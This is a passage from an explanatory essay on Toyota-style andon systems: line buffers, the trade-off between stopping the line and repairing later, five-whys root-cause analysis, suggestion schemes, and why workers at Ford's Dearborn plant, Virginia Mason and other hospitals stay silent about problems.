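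Small teams are expensive, though. The illustrative line needs ten leaders if each has six stations and only two if each has thirty. That is 70 people instead of 62, or 13% more wages, while cutting the response time from 20 seconds to 5 yields only 8% more cars. If wages were the plant's only cost, the extra leaders would not pay for themselves by preventing stops. But a halted line also leaves the building and machinery idle, and the leaders do other useful work. AllAboutLean mentions small repairs and standing in for workers who are absent or need the toilet. So Toyota does sometimes give a leader a production job. When a leader stands in for an absent worker, the leader of the next team answers calls for both teams and has farther to walk.

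### Line segments and buffers

The final assembly line in a large car plant has several hundred stations. If the line were unbroken, a problem at any station could halt all the others. Toyota divides the line into segments with small buffers of cars between them. In the layout Liker and Meier describe, the segments are straight and joined by U-shaped turns, with the buffers at the turns. Flinchbaugh gives 20 to 40 stations per segment. Each segment has a group leader, who supervises three or four team leaders and can let the segment stop without asking the rest of the plant.

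If a segment stops for two minutes on a line with a 60-second takt, the next segment keeps working by using two cars from the buffer after the stopped segment, and the previous segment keeps working by adding two cars to the buffer before it. This works only if the buffer after the stopped segment has at least two cars in it and the buffer before it has room for two more, so the plant has to keep its buffers partly full.

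A plant with 300 stations could consist of five segments like the illustrative line. Without buffers between them, the plant would have 0.25 stops per cycle and lose 11% of its output. With buffers large enough to absorb every stop, it would lose only the 2.4% that each segment loses on its own. Real buffers are smaller, so a real plant's loss would fall between these two figures.

Flinchbaugh admits that the buffers seem to break Toyota's rule against unnecessary stock. Like any stock, they also delay the discovery of defects, but only between segments, because no cars wait between stations within a segment. Liker and Meier say the buffers hold at most about ten minutes of production in total.

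Flinchbaugh's case, which grew out of a project at Chrysler, is more generous. It has six segments of 33 stations, and each buffer can hold 15 vehicles, or about 26 minutes of production at his pace of one car every 103 seconds. The upstream segment runs slightly faster, at 100 seconds a car, so that it can refill the buffer after a stop. It gains only three seconds on each car, so after a one-minute stop it needs 20 cars, or more than half an hour, to catch up. Even so, the last segment has no car to work on for 8% of the time.

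Buffers, extra speed and shorter segments all cost money. In *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design*, the thesis behind the case, Flinchbaugh (1998) concludes that making the work less variable is the better method because it gives the same benefit without the investment. People still have to spend time solving problems, but a plant that halves its calls can halve its losses without extra floor space or conveyor.

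### Stopping now or repairing later

Once the leader has run out of time, the plant can either stop the line or let the car go on and repair it later. Li and Blumenfeld, two researchers at General Motors, compared these options by deriving formulas for the rate at which a line produces units without defects. In *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005), they conclude that stopping to fix the problem produces more defect-free units when repairs are short. They returned to the subject in *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006).

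Simple arithmetic on the illustrative line, which is not their formula, shows why the length of the repair matters. Let *T* be the takt time, *q* the number of unsolved calls per cycle and *S* the length of a stop. If the line stops for each one, it makes a good car every *T* + *qS* seconds. If it never stops, it makes a car every *T* seconds, but a fraction *q* of them are faulty. Stopping gives more good cars when

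*S* < *T* / (1 − *q*)

When *q* is small, this means a stop shorter than about one takt time, because a stop of that length loses one good car, just as a faulty car does. With *q* at 0.05, the line makes 58.5 good cars an hour if each stop lasts 30 seconds, against 57 if it never stops. If each stop lasted two minutes, it would make only 54.5 and would do better to keep going.

This comparison treats the faulty cars as lost. If a repair area fixes them afterwards, the line that never stops eventually delivers all 60. *The good, the bad and the ugly* (1990) compares stopping with off-line repair, using queueing theory and simulation based on an actual factory. In the model, stopping makes repairs quicker and workers more aware of defects, so they cause fewer. In many cases stopping still produced less than a traditional repair shop. The best results came from dividing the line and putting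 small buffers between the segments, which is roughly what Toyota does.

Shin and Min (1995), in *An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing*, calculated total cost instead of output and found that stopping the line saved more money than off-line repair. The two results are compatible because a plant can make slightly fewer cars and still spend less overall. Both come from models, so they depend on the models' assumptions and cannot settle what a particular factory should do.

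The cost of a stop depends on whether the plant can make up the lost production. If the 60 workers each cost $40 an hour, 30 seconds of their time costs $20. A plant with spare capacity loses little more than that. But if a plant can sell every car it makes and earns $2,000 on each after paying for materials, the same stop loses it half a car, or $1,000. A $40 off-line repair is therefore more expensive than a stop in the first plant but far cheaper than one in the second.

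Passing the car on therefore makes most sense when the plant is at full capacity, the fault is a one-off and a repairer can easily reach it. Toyota seems to accept this in practice. Lean Blog reported from the Takaoka visit that workers might be able to fix a steering wheel at the end of the line, but not a wiring harness deep inside the car. The guide described the difficult decisions as a choice between losing $1 million now and $10 million later.

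The repair area also has to keep up. If the illustrative line never stops, it sends out three faulty cars an hour. A repair area that can fix only two and a half an hour falls behind by eight cars in a 16-hour day, and the backlog grows until the plant adds repairers, reduces defects or pauses production. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), the Sterling Heights truck plant eventually halted all production to work through a backlog of trucks it had built wrong.

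## Turning a stop into a changed process

When the team leader replaced the worker's bolt in 15 seconds, the car left the station with the defect fixed and the line kept moving. That was containment, but the next bolt was just as likely to turn without tightening. A countermeasure takes longer and often needs people who were not near the line when the worker pulled the cord.

Suppose this fault turns up once in 400 cars. At 60 cars an hour and 16 hours a day, the worker calls about 2.4 times a day, or 600 times in a year of 250 days. If one call in twelve stops the line for 30 seconds, the fault causes 50 stops a year and the plant builds 25 fewer cars. It loses $50,000 if it earns $2,000 on each car and can sell every one. A plant with spare capacity loses only about $1,000 in idle wages and could leave the fault unfixed for years, but it would still be relying on the worker to notice every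 bad bolt.

### One fault, from the record to the new standard

After each call, the leader writes down the time, the car, what was wrong and what he did. He can learn little from a single entry, but after ten working days he has 24, divided about evenly between the two shifts, and 19 of them involve the same bolt, one of four on the bracket. Carelessness by one person would probably show up on only one shift, and a bad box of bolts would affect all four positions.

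He then goes to the station, watches 20 cars go by and keeps the spoiled bolts. The worker holds the bracket up with her left hand and drives the bolt with a power wrench in her right. The wrench comes in at an angle, which he could not have learned from his record.

Now he can ask why. The "five whys" is the practice of asking why repeatedly, traditionally five times, until the answer is something the plant can change for good:

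- Why did the bolt turn without tightening? Its thread was stripped.
- Why was it stripped? The bolt went into the hole at an angle.
- Why did it go in at an angle? The worker used the power wrench from the first turn instead of starting the bolt with her fingers.
- Why did she do that? Her other hand was holding up the bracket.
- Why was she holding it up? Nothing else supports the bracket until the first bolt is in.

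Someone who stopped at the first answer might order harder bolts. Someone who stopped at the third might tell the worker to start the bolts by hand, which she can't do while holding the bracket. The last answer suggests adding a small support to hold the bracket.

The chain is still a guess, but the leader can test part of it on a scrap body. He drives in ten bolts at an angle and ten straight. If the straight ones strip as often, he has the wrong cause. If they strip less often, he tries a rest on one shift for a week while the other shift carries on as before. Without that comparison, he might credit the rest for an improvement that came from a better box of bolts delivered the same day.

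If the trial works, the standard work changes so that the worker hangs the bracket on the rest, starts each bolt two turns by hand, and then uses the wrench. The new sequence has to fit within the takt time, and both shifts have to learn it. Until someone rewrites the standard, the improvement depends on workers remembering it.

The leader also has to check that the fault stays away, and one shift without a stripped bolt is weak evidence that it will. If the rest had made no difference, the chance of *n* cars in a row without a stripped bolt would be about e^(−*n*/400). For one shift of 480 cars, that is 30%. The chance falls to 5% after about 1,200 cars, a little over a day of production. For a fault that occurs once in 20,000 cars, reaching 5% would take 60,000 cars, or about three months' production. With faults that rare, it is more practical to check the cause, for example by watching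 whether the bolts now go in straight.

Teams also tend to choose a station just after an unusually bad spell, and such a station often improves the following week whatever anyone does.

### The weakness of the five whys

The five whys follows one chain of causes, but a fault can have several. Perhaps a bolt strips only when it starts crooked and the hole is also slightly out of place because a fixture in the body shop has worn. The rest that helps bolts start straight would then prevent most of the stripping, and the leader would never learn about the worn fixture, which might be causing trouble at other stations.

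The questioner also decides when to stop asking why. A supervisor who wants to blame the worker can stop at her failure to start the bolt by hand. Someone else could go past the missing rest and ask why the designers gave the bracket no tab to hang from, and then why nobody tried fitting it before production began. The method has no rule for choosing among these answers, so two honest people can start from the same bolt and find different "root causes".

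The Lean Enterprise Institute gives a much more serious example of relying on one cause. After problems with the flight-stabilising software on the 737 MAX, Boeing identified too much trust in pilots as the root cause of risky decisions about the software. People at Boeing and elsewhere thought they had fixed everything in 2020. Regulators later grounded the aircraft again because four bolts were missing after a manual assembly job. However Boeing had found the first cause, correcting it did not prevent a fault with a different cause.

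A team can guard against this by writing down every answer to each "why" and testing the likely ones. It should also ask separately why nobody caught the fault earlier, since that may have a different cause. The team can then check its reasoning against the later count. If the rest only reduces stripped bolts from one in 400 cars to one in 800, some of the cause is still there.

### Who may change what

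The worker can propose any change, but she can't adopt it on her own, because the other shift uses the same station and the next worker depends on the result. Koichi Shimizu's *Reorienting Kaizen Activities at Toyota* (2004) describes how Toyota divided this authority. Group leaders improved the way their people worked, and their main function was to set the standard work and standard times. Chief leaders, one level up, changed processes across several groups. Plant engineers dealt with equipment and with problems that the leaders' usual methods couldn't solve. If the parts were defective, Toyota asked the supplier's engineers to find and correct the cause.

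For the bracket, this division might work as follows:

| Possible change | Who tries it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start the bolts by hand | Worker and team leader | Group leader, who rewrites the standard |
| Move part of the job to another group's station | The two group leaders | Chief leader |
| Fit a powered arm to hold the bracket | Plant engineer | Plant engineer, with the production engineering division for large changes |
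| Add a tab to the bracket | Design engineers | Product design |

The table applies Shimizu's account to an invented case, and a real plant would have more exceptions. A simple rest falls between the first row and the third. Toyota also had "kaizen groups" that made tools and machines when people on the shop floor asked for them, so a leader with an idea for a rest didn't have to build it himself.

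A team leader can safely run a small trial without an engineer if he can undo the change and it doesn't alter the product. An engineer should approve anything that affects the bolt's tightness, a safety device or the part itself, because a worker and a leader watching one station may not see the harm. For example, a looser bolt could pass every check in the plant and fail two years later.

### Quality circles and the suggestion scheme

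A *quality circle* is a small group of workers who meet to study problems in their own work. Toyota's *Total Quality Management (TQM)*, a company timeline, dates the forerunner of its circles to 1962 and says that from 1975 Toyota encouraged workers to run the circles themselves. According to Shimizu, members took turns as leader and chose the problem they would discuss. Management cared less about the savings than about giving workers practice in finding problems and in speaking to and leading a group. Toyota chose its supervisors from among the workers, so the circles trained the people who would later write the standards.

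The suggestion scheme is older. Toyota started it in 1951, modelling it on Ford's after the 1950 visits. According to *Making Work More Fun and Fruitful* (Toyota Times, 2024), an article on the company's own news site, Toyota was then short of money and equipment, and about a quarter of its workers had left after a labour dispute in 1950. Ideas from the remaining workers cost the company little.

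The early rules made it easy to take part. Gemba Academy reports that workers put their ideas in a box and didn't need a manager's permission. They could also suggest ideas verbally or have a shop-floor engineer help write them down. A suggestion can still earn a small reward, and Toyota Times mentions 500 yen. According to Lean Blog's *Toyota Copied Ford’s Suggestion System* (2026), Eiji Toyoda later said that the scheme had first emphasised individual ideas, and that more suggestions came from teams as the company took up group activities.

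### What the suggestion counts measure

Toyota (1973) said in an October press release that employees had made 789 suggestions in 1951 and 168,000 in fiscal 1972. It expected more than 250,000 in 1973 from 43,000 employees, or about six each. The share it adopted rose from 29% in 1956 to 76% in 1972. By 1990, employees in Japan were making nearly two million proposals a year and had implemented 97% of them, according to a company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Means by Kaizen and Job Ownership* (2026).

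Toyota's timeline also gives the dates when the running total passed various milestones, and Toyota UK's *Power to the people* confirms the year for 20 million. Dividing each increase by the time it took gives a rough annual rate:

| Period | Suggestions added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 to May 1974 | 1 million | 44,000 |
| May 1974 to June 1981 | 4 million | 560,000 |
| June 1981 to April 1984 | 5 million | 1.8 million |
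| April 1984 to 1988 | 10 million | More than 2 million |
| 1988 to August 1995 | 10 million | About 1.4 million |
| August 1995 to August 2011 | 10 million | 625,000 |

The suggestion rate peaked in the 1980s and had fallen by more than two-thirds by the 2000s. The counts mostly measure how many people took part and how hard the company encouraged them to, so the fall is weak evidence that Toyota became much worse at improving its processes. In the early 1970s, Toyota set targets for the number of suggestions, and from 1972 it gave an award to the division with the most per person. Between December 1972 and August 1973, employees made 190,865 suggestions against a target of 158,730. Toyota dropped the company-wide target in December 1982, but the number of suggestions kept rising for several years, so the target can't have been the only incentive.

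The adoption rate is also hard to interpret. Ideas may have improved, the company may have become more willing to accept small ones, or workers may have begun to write up changes after making them. If most workers did that, a 97% rate would be nearly automatic. Lean Blog's Mark Graban says that other organisations' suggestion programmes usually implement 2% to 5% of ideas, and that a very well-run kaizen programme might reach 80%. Those programmes may count ideas at a much earlier stage than Toyota did, so the comparison doesn't show that Toyota's ideas were twenty times better.

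The value of the ideas varied enormously. As a "typical" useful suggestion, Toyota's release describes a device for setting piston rings automatically, which saved the full working time of 15 employees and at least ¥24 million a year. Most suggestions must have saved far less labour, because if all those Toyota adopted in fiscal 1972 had saved as much, they would have freed 1.9 million employees, more than 40 times the number it had.

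According to the release, about 70% of the suggestions concerned simplifying, eliminating or automating production processes, while only 10% were about product quality. An idea can serve both purposes, as the bracket rest does, but the suggestions were much less focused on preventing defects than people commonly assume.

### Kaizen and the company's cost targets

In 1977, Sugimori, Kusunoki and Cho, who worked at Toyota, described a "respect-for-human" system in which workers actively took part in running and improving their own workshops. Shimizu argues that this account leaves out most of what mattered economically. He distinguishes voluntary kaizen, done through circles and suggestions, from organised kaizen, which supervisors and engineers did as part of their jobs. He estimates that workers contributed no more than about 10% of the total gains. This figure is only a guide to the scale,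 because it comes from one Toyota manager's rough impression, though a book by Eiji Ogawa gives the same figure.

Until about 1990, organised kaizen followed targets from above. For materials, tools and energy, top management decided how much to save and divided the sum among production divisions, sections and finally work groups. For labour, Toyota measured each group's production efficiency every month:

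efficiency = (standard time per unit × good units made) / hours actually worked

Suppose a group with a standard time of 30 minutes a unit makes 6,400 good units in 3,200 hours, for an efficiency of 1.00. If small improvements let it make the same number in 2,880 hours, its efficiency rises to 1.11. Toyota sorted its work groups into four classes by efficiency and paid a higher allowance to the more efficient ones. By the end of the 1980s, this allowance made up almost 60% of a worker's standard monthly wage, so groups had a strong reason to improve.

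The group couldn't keep the whole advantage, however. If the average efficiency in the top class was 1.05, management cut the group's standard time to about 28 minutes, which brought its efficiency back to that average. Management also told the group to work with fewer people. To keep its place, the group had to find more improvements.

The formula counted only good units, so defects reduced pay. Line stops also reduced pay, because they added hours without adding cars. The group therefore had a reason to find the cause of a fault that stopped the line every week, but also to avoid pulling the cord.

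By contrast, Mitsuru Kawai, a Toyota executive who began on the shop floor, tells Toyota Times that kaizen is meant to make jobs easier, and that productivity follows. Both accounts fit a case like the bracket, where the rest benefits the worker and the company by sparing her arm and saving her a few seconds. But they differ over who gets those seconds. Under the rule that Shimizu describes, much of the saving went into a tighter standard. The American critics Parker and Slaughter, whom he cites, called the result "management by stress".

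Toyota itself came to think it had gone too far. During the boom of the late 1980s it couldn't find enough workers, and in 1990 a quarter of its newly hired young workers left within their first year. The company formed a committee with its union and changed the system. Plants began to propose their own efficiency targets, which a central council still reviewed. Toyota stopped using the best time ever recorded as the standard and instead used the time workers actually needed, measured three months after production began. By 1993 the allowance was down to 20% of the standard wage for production workers.

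Shimizu's evidence, mainly from Toyota's internal documents and his own visits, covers the formal rules well. It doesn't show how many improvements workers would have made without those rules, but it makes it hard to attribute Toyota's savings mainly to the suggestion box.

### A plant that learned in eight weeks

The best data on how a factory reduces its defects come from an unnamed carmaker's assembly plant. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through several hundred operations there over one production year. The plant had just redesigned its cars, rearranged the line and organised its workers into teams. Its equipment then stayed essentially the same all year, so new machines can't explain the fall in defects.

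In mid-August, when regular production began, the plant recorded about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later the figure was about 20, and by the end of the year it was about 10. The researchers put the fall in the first eight weeks at more than 80% in the paper's introduction but at 70% in its results section, which fits the figures of 70 and 20. They also fitted a curve in which defects halve each time total output grows tenfold. Total output grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks, so the curve implies a fall of about 75%.

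The plant's quality audits make it unlikely that workers had just stopped reporting defects as the year went on. Inspectors examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day in great detail, and the audit scores also improved by about 70% in eight to ten weeks. The most serious faults declined fastest.

Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift, whose workers' only experience with these cars was a week of watching the first shift. The second shift began with slightly fewer defects than the first and averaged 5% to 10% fewer over the year. It should have begun with far more if the skill had belonged mainly to the first shift's workers. Syverson told Chicago Booth that the new workers were probably also less experienced in general, because senior workers could choose their shift and most preferred the first.

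Other results point the same way:

- The worst fifth of stations caused more than 80% of all defects, and about 90% in the first third of the year. Stations that did badly on one shift usually did badly on the other, with different people working there.
- Absent workers made little difference. Cutting absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1%.
- Each new version of the car started with many more defects, even though experienced workers were building it. The third version still had about 16 per car at the end of the year, against about 8 for the other two.

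The researchers conclude that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment, layout and procedures, and they offer an explanation of how it got there. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and managers visited about every two weeks to decide with the team what they could fix at a reasonable cost. They might move a tool or change the order of the operations. When the second shift arrived, it worked at stations that already had these changes.

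This is encouraging for anyone planning to use AI workers, which would start every task as newcomers. But workers on the first shift remembered their problems long enough to write them on the board, and people then acted on them.

The evidence for the whiteboards themselves is weaker. Every team had one, so the researchers couldn't compare teams with and without them, and engineers may have made many of the changes on their own. The new shift may also have learned a lot during its week of watching. The researchers reply that this could explain why the new shift matched the first, but not why it did better. Workers did hold some of the knowledge. Defects were about 6% higher on Mondays than on another weekday, which may partly reflect a weekend away from the job.

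One extra defect on a car meant about 0.1 extra defects on the next car, and a smaller effect remained for at least 15 cars. If the plant had mainly become quicker at containing problems, this effect should have shrunk during the year. It stayed about the same, so the plant improved because fewer problems started.

It doesn't seem to have concentrated all its effort on the worst stations. Good and bad stations improved by about the same percentage, and just over half of the stations in the worst fifth early in the year were still there at the end. A planner with limited time should still begin with the worst stations, because halving the defects at a station that causes 100 prevents 50, while halving them at one that causes two prevents only one.

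Attention was limited at this plant too. While managers were starting the second shift, defects on the first shift rose by about 15%. When the plant introduced the third version of the car, defects on the most similar version rose by almost 30%. *Organizational Responses to Product Cycles*, a later working paper on a leading carmaker, also finds that defects jump when new models arrive. That company responded by training people in problem-solving and promoting lower- and mid-level employees to handle the harder problems.

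Levitt and his colleagues could measure only a modest financial benefit. Each extra defect during assembly added about 48 cents to a car's warranty costs, so 60 fewer defects saved about $29 a car, or $5.4 million over the year. This estimate covers only early claims and leaves out the cost of repairs inside the plant and any customers the company would have lost.

These figures all come from the 2012 working paper and describe one plant in one unusual year. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013, Levitt and colleagues still conclude that workers didn't retain most of the knowledge, but they say more clearly that workers were an important channel through which the plant acquired it.

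### Experiments on rewards and training

We can't tell from the car plant what would have happened if nobody had asked the workers for their ideas. A company could get closer to an answer by dividing its teams at random and paying for approved ideas in half of them. If the payments improved the ideas but didn't increase their number, a manager who only counted suggestions, the measure Toyota used in its targets, would think the payments had failed. The company would also need enough teams to distinguish the effect of the payments from chance. A result from office staff might not hold for workers on a line.

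Randomised trials of kaizen training would be useful too, because firms that choose kaizen may already have better managers. But Bianchi and Giorcelli note that most trials of management training involve few firms and teach a bundle of practices, usually only to owners or top executives. If one course teaches a workshop owner to tidy the tools, keep accounts and listen to his workers, higher profits don't show which lesson helped. To find out what workers' proposals add, researchers would have to teach some owners the whole course and others everything except how to collect and use workers' ideas.

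## Why workers stay silent and copied systems fail

A cord is no use if the worker who notices a fault doesn't pull it. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, reported for the BBC that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. He attributed the low number at Ford to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

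### What a pull count measures

Even the Georgetown figure is uncertain. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, takes a much higher one from the plant's virtual tour: 5,000 pulls a day, at a plant building 2,000 vehicles a day. Over a five-day week that makes 25,000 pulls, more than twelve times the BBC's number. The two figures may come from different years, but they may also count different things:

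- Calls or stops. The BBC article describes a pull as stopping the line, while the tour describes an alert. If one call in twelve led to a stop, as on the illustrative line, 5,000 calls a day would cause about 2,080 stops a week. That rate is invented, so the close match is luck, but both figures could be right.
- One pull or two. A counter on the cord would also record the team leader's second pull, so one problem could count as two.
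- Defects or everything. The tour includes workers who have fallen behind, lack a part or want help for any other reason.
- One line or several. At the plant's 55-second takt, a single line would need more than 30 hours to build 2,000 vehicles, so the daily figure must cover at least two lines. The BBC's may cover less.

None of this comes close to explaining why workers at Ford's Dearborn plant pulled the cord only twice a week. Assuming the plant built 5,000 trucks a week, they called for help once every 2,500 trucks. By comparison, the assembly plant that Levitt and colleagues studied still recorded about ten defects per car after a year of improvement. Mark Graban of Lean Blog guesses that the two pulls were just someone testing the cord.

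A low count can still mean that a plant has few problems. It can also mean that workers are afraid to call, or that they have stopped bothering because nobody comes. In Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), Graban considers fear the likelier explanation at Dearborn, but he has no defect counts for the two plants. Such counts would help, as three invented plants show:

| Plant | Quality calls per day | Defects found later per day | Share called at the station |
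|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| B | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| C | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Plants A and B have the same number of calls, but only B has a problem with silence. Plant C has twenty times as many calls as A and catches the same share of its defects. The comparison is fair only if it leaves out defects that no worker could have seen, such as a pedal that sticks after years of wear. It also can't show whether workers stay silent because they are afraid or because they think calling is useless, so someone would have to ask the workers at B or watch what happens when one of them calls.

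### What happened at Dearborn

Ford had tried hard to make the system work, according to Jeffrey Liker in Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024). Former Toyota people advised the plant for a couple of years before it opened. Ford created team leaders to answer the calls, and spent eight to ten months training people and writing the standard work. A few weeks before the launch, it laid off workers elsewhere in the River Rouge complex. Under the seniority rules, hundreds of those laid-off workers could take jobs at the new plant from the people Ford had just trained.

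Ford's finance staff had meanwhile decided to cut the team leader role unless Dearborn outperformed Kentucky Truck, which built the same trucks without team leaders. Dearborn performed worse, and Ford concluded that team leaders didn't work. The comparison was weak evidence for this, because Dearborn was starting up with new people while Kentucky Truck was running normally. Liker thinks the original plan would have succeeded, though he admits he can't prove it. He was also hardly neutral, since he had helped Dearborn's managers present their work at his conference.

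Nobody seems to know whether things improved later. Former Ford staff told Graban that the culture got much better under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and that most of the gain has since disappeared. But Graban notes in *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (Lean Blog, 2026) that almost all the former Ford practitioners he contacted had left between 2003 and 2008, so they know about Mulally's tenure and what followed mostly at second hand.

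Toyota's own plants sometimes fail to maintain their culture too. Liker describes a chart at its British plant that shows the culture declining and recovering several times, with one decline after the company offered managers buyouts and then hired outsiders. When Toyota's support centre in America helps another company, it spends eight or nine months in one supervisor's area before deciding how to spread the method. Dearborn had about as long, but it lost the people it had trained.

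### Nobody answers

Some workers stay silent because calling for help has never achieved anything. Graban, in *Psychological Safety*, calls this the "futility factor" and warns that it can remain after a company removes the fear of speaking up. In an anonymous 2019 online review found by Lean Blog, a logistics employee at Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote that team leaders were normally covering a station and not really available to help. Anonymous reviews can't establish how a plant runs.

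Better evidence comes from Virginia Mason Medical Center, a Seattle hospital that copied the andon. Before 2002, its staff reported errors on forms that typically sat on a shelf for months. Sarah Patterson, one of its leaders, heard several reasons for not reporting: it took too long, colleagues would shun whoever did it, and nothing had happened the last time. This account comes from *Safety Crusade*, a book chapter published by the hospital's own Virginia Mason Institute. It is sympathetic to the hospital but describes the early mistakes in some detail.

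The hospital introduced "patient safety alerts" in 2002, after its executives watched workers in Japan stop the line. Any employee could call one, and an executive had to stop other work and respond. At first only significant events qualified, and people wasted time arguing about which events those were. In February 2005 the hospital began accepting every concern and sorting it by severity. About 1% of alerts were red (life-threatening or otherwise very serious), 8% were orange, and the rest were yellow, which included concerns as minor as an out-of-date tuna sandwich. From 2007, executives had to present every red alert to a committee of the board, and only the board could close it.

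By early 2004 an estimated third of employees had called an alert, which the chapter attributes to quick repairs of problems that had bothered people for years. The hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*, and by the end of that year it averaged 879 a month, about 9 red, 70 orange and 800 yellow. A hospital that asks staff to report every concern therefore needs people to answer hundreds of small ones each month, or staff will soon conclude again that reporting is futile.

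The count is a poor measure of how dangerous the hospital was. When a newspaper noted that Virginia Mason had reported more harmful events than Seattle's other three large hospitals, a state health official replied that the hospital was generally more conscientious about reporting them.

The visible sign of this cause is delay. An outsider can time how long a caller waits, check whether the team leader has his own station and find the oldest unresolved problem on the list. Liker says Toyota team leaders generally have five days to solve a recurring problem before they must pass it to the group leader, so a list full of month-old entries would mean the rule had lapsed.

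### Blame

Even at Georgetown, workers were afraid to pull the cord. Fujio Cho, the plant's first president, told Liker that this was his biggest surprise in America. He went to the shop floor every day to tell workers they wouldn't get into trouble.

Their caution can be quite rational. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability *p* that a connector is loose. A false alarm costs her *c* in irritation and embarrassment, while staying silent about a real fault costs her *b* on average. Looking only at her own interests, she should call when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

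*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If the plant punishes a missed fault ten times as severely as a false alarm but traces only one fault in twenty to the person responsible, *b* is half of *c*, and she should call only when she is at least 67% sure. If her team leader treats false alarms kindly and cuts *c* to a tenth, the threshold drops to 17%. Lean Blog argues that a caller's reputation depends on what the supervisor does in the first ten seconds. By this formula, that could matter more than harsher punishment for missed faults. The formula leaves out conscience, though. Laura Wilshire, who pulled the cord over a badly fitted seat belt in the BBC's report, said she didn't like to let such things go because they mattered to the buyers.

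A 2002 survey at Virginia Mason found that most employees expected punishment or dismissal if they reported their own mistakes. The turning point came when a nurse refused to start a patient's chemotherapy because two required tests were missing. The doctor told her to go ahead, so she called the chief of cancer services, who backed her. The doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her. The chief called an alert about the doctor's behaviour, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. In the institute's later version, the nurse called the alerts herself. Senior executives thanked the nurse personally, and the story spread through the building.

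The alert system still failed in the hospital's worst case. In November 2004 a technician filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of contrast dye, and a doctor injected it into Mary McClinton, a 69-year-old patient, who died 19 days later. Both liquids were clear and stood in identical steel bowls, because the hospital had recently replaced its brown antiseptic with a colourless one. Some people who had come into the room before that day had wondered whether the set-up was safe but kept their doubts to themselves, even though the hospital already had a way to raise an alert and executives who would answer. The hospital responded with a poka-yoke, putting the antiseptic on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe.

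By 2013, 80% of respondents to the hospital's safety survey said that staff would speak up freely about a danger to patients. Participation in the survey had risen from 16% of staff in 2004 to 88%. Liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. These are the hospital's own figures, without a comparison hospital, and it changed many other things in those years. Even after a decade of effort, one in five respondents did not say that staff would speak up freely.

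An outsider can often spot blame from the first question asked after a worker calls for help. At Toyota, Liker says, a senior manager who asked a worker directly why she had pulled the cord would be out of line. He should ask the group leader, who is supposed to know. Reports without any bad news are another sign of blame. Mulally's managers at Ford coded all their reports green in the first few meetings, even though the company was losing a lot of money. When one manager brought a yellow report about a possible launch delay, Mulally applauded, and others became more open, according to Radiology Business' *Beyond the Blame Game*.

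### Targets that punish stops

A supervisor can be kind to workers who pull the cord and still want the line to keep moving. Suppose her bonus depends on the number of cars that leave her segment. On a line with a 60-second takt, a 30-second stop reduces her count by half a car. If she instead lets a car through with a loose wiring harness, her count stays the same, and the repair area pays for removing the seats and carpet to reach the harness. She would pass the car on even if the repair cost the company fifty times as much as the stop.

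When Graban worked at a General Motors engine plant in the mid-1990s, a machinist told him he wanted to stop the line for quality checks but management said to keep it running. In 2026 Graban read about sixty recent reviews by employees at three Ford plants and found much the same complaint. He also found it in reviews of BMW and Mercedes plants in the American South. People with complaints are more likely to write reviews, so the reviews show only that the complaint still exists. A retired worker from Toyota's Georgetown plant told him that the cord worked well at first, but that pressure not to stop the line began once Americans were running the plant.

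Toyota's old efficiency allowance gave work groups a similar reason to avoid the cord. The supervisor's scorecard can show whether a plant has this problem. If it counts stops but not defects found later, the supervisor has an incentive to discourage calls.

### Workarounds that hide the fault

Many workers never report a problem because they fix it themselves and get on with the job, not because they are afraid or resigned. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed twelve. They chose eight of the hospitals for their excellent nursing, so bad nursing is unlikely to explain what they found.

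They recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medicine for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of the work, mostly missing supplies, equipment or information. For 93% of these problems, the nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient and told nobody. In the other 7%, a nurse at least drew someone's attention to the problem.

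At that rate, a nurse runs into five or six problems in an eight-hour shift and mentions one about every two or three shifts. The manager of a unit with ten nurses on duty would hear about four of the 55 problems in a shift, and she might reasonably think the unit was running well.

A nurse who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took several sets from another unit, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever supplied it didn't learn of the shortage. She described working around problems as part of her job. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed such workarounds said they felt gratified when they succeeded, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to work this way. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially quick with such fixes.

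Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually consider strengths. Nurses take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong, hospitals staff units so efficiently that nobody has spare time, and "empowered" units have few managers nearby. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift coping with failures. The researchers estimated that the lost time costs a 200-bed hospital at least $256,000 a year.

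A third of the observation took place at one small hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. If having a researcher watching changed the nurses' behavior, it presumably made them report more, so the true figure would be worse than 93%.

The same thing can happen on a line. If the worker with the stripped bolts had kept spares in her pocket and swapped them herself, she would have lost only a few seconds each time, but the leader's record would have been empty and nobody would have thought of a rest for the bracket. The signs to look for are spare parts in pockets, private stocks in cupboards and home-made tools. Asking workers what they had to go and find that day also helps, because people who say they have no problems will often answer that question readily.

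### Daihatsu and Boeing

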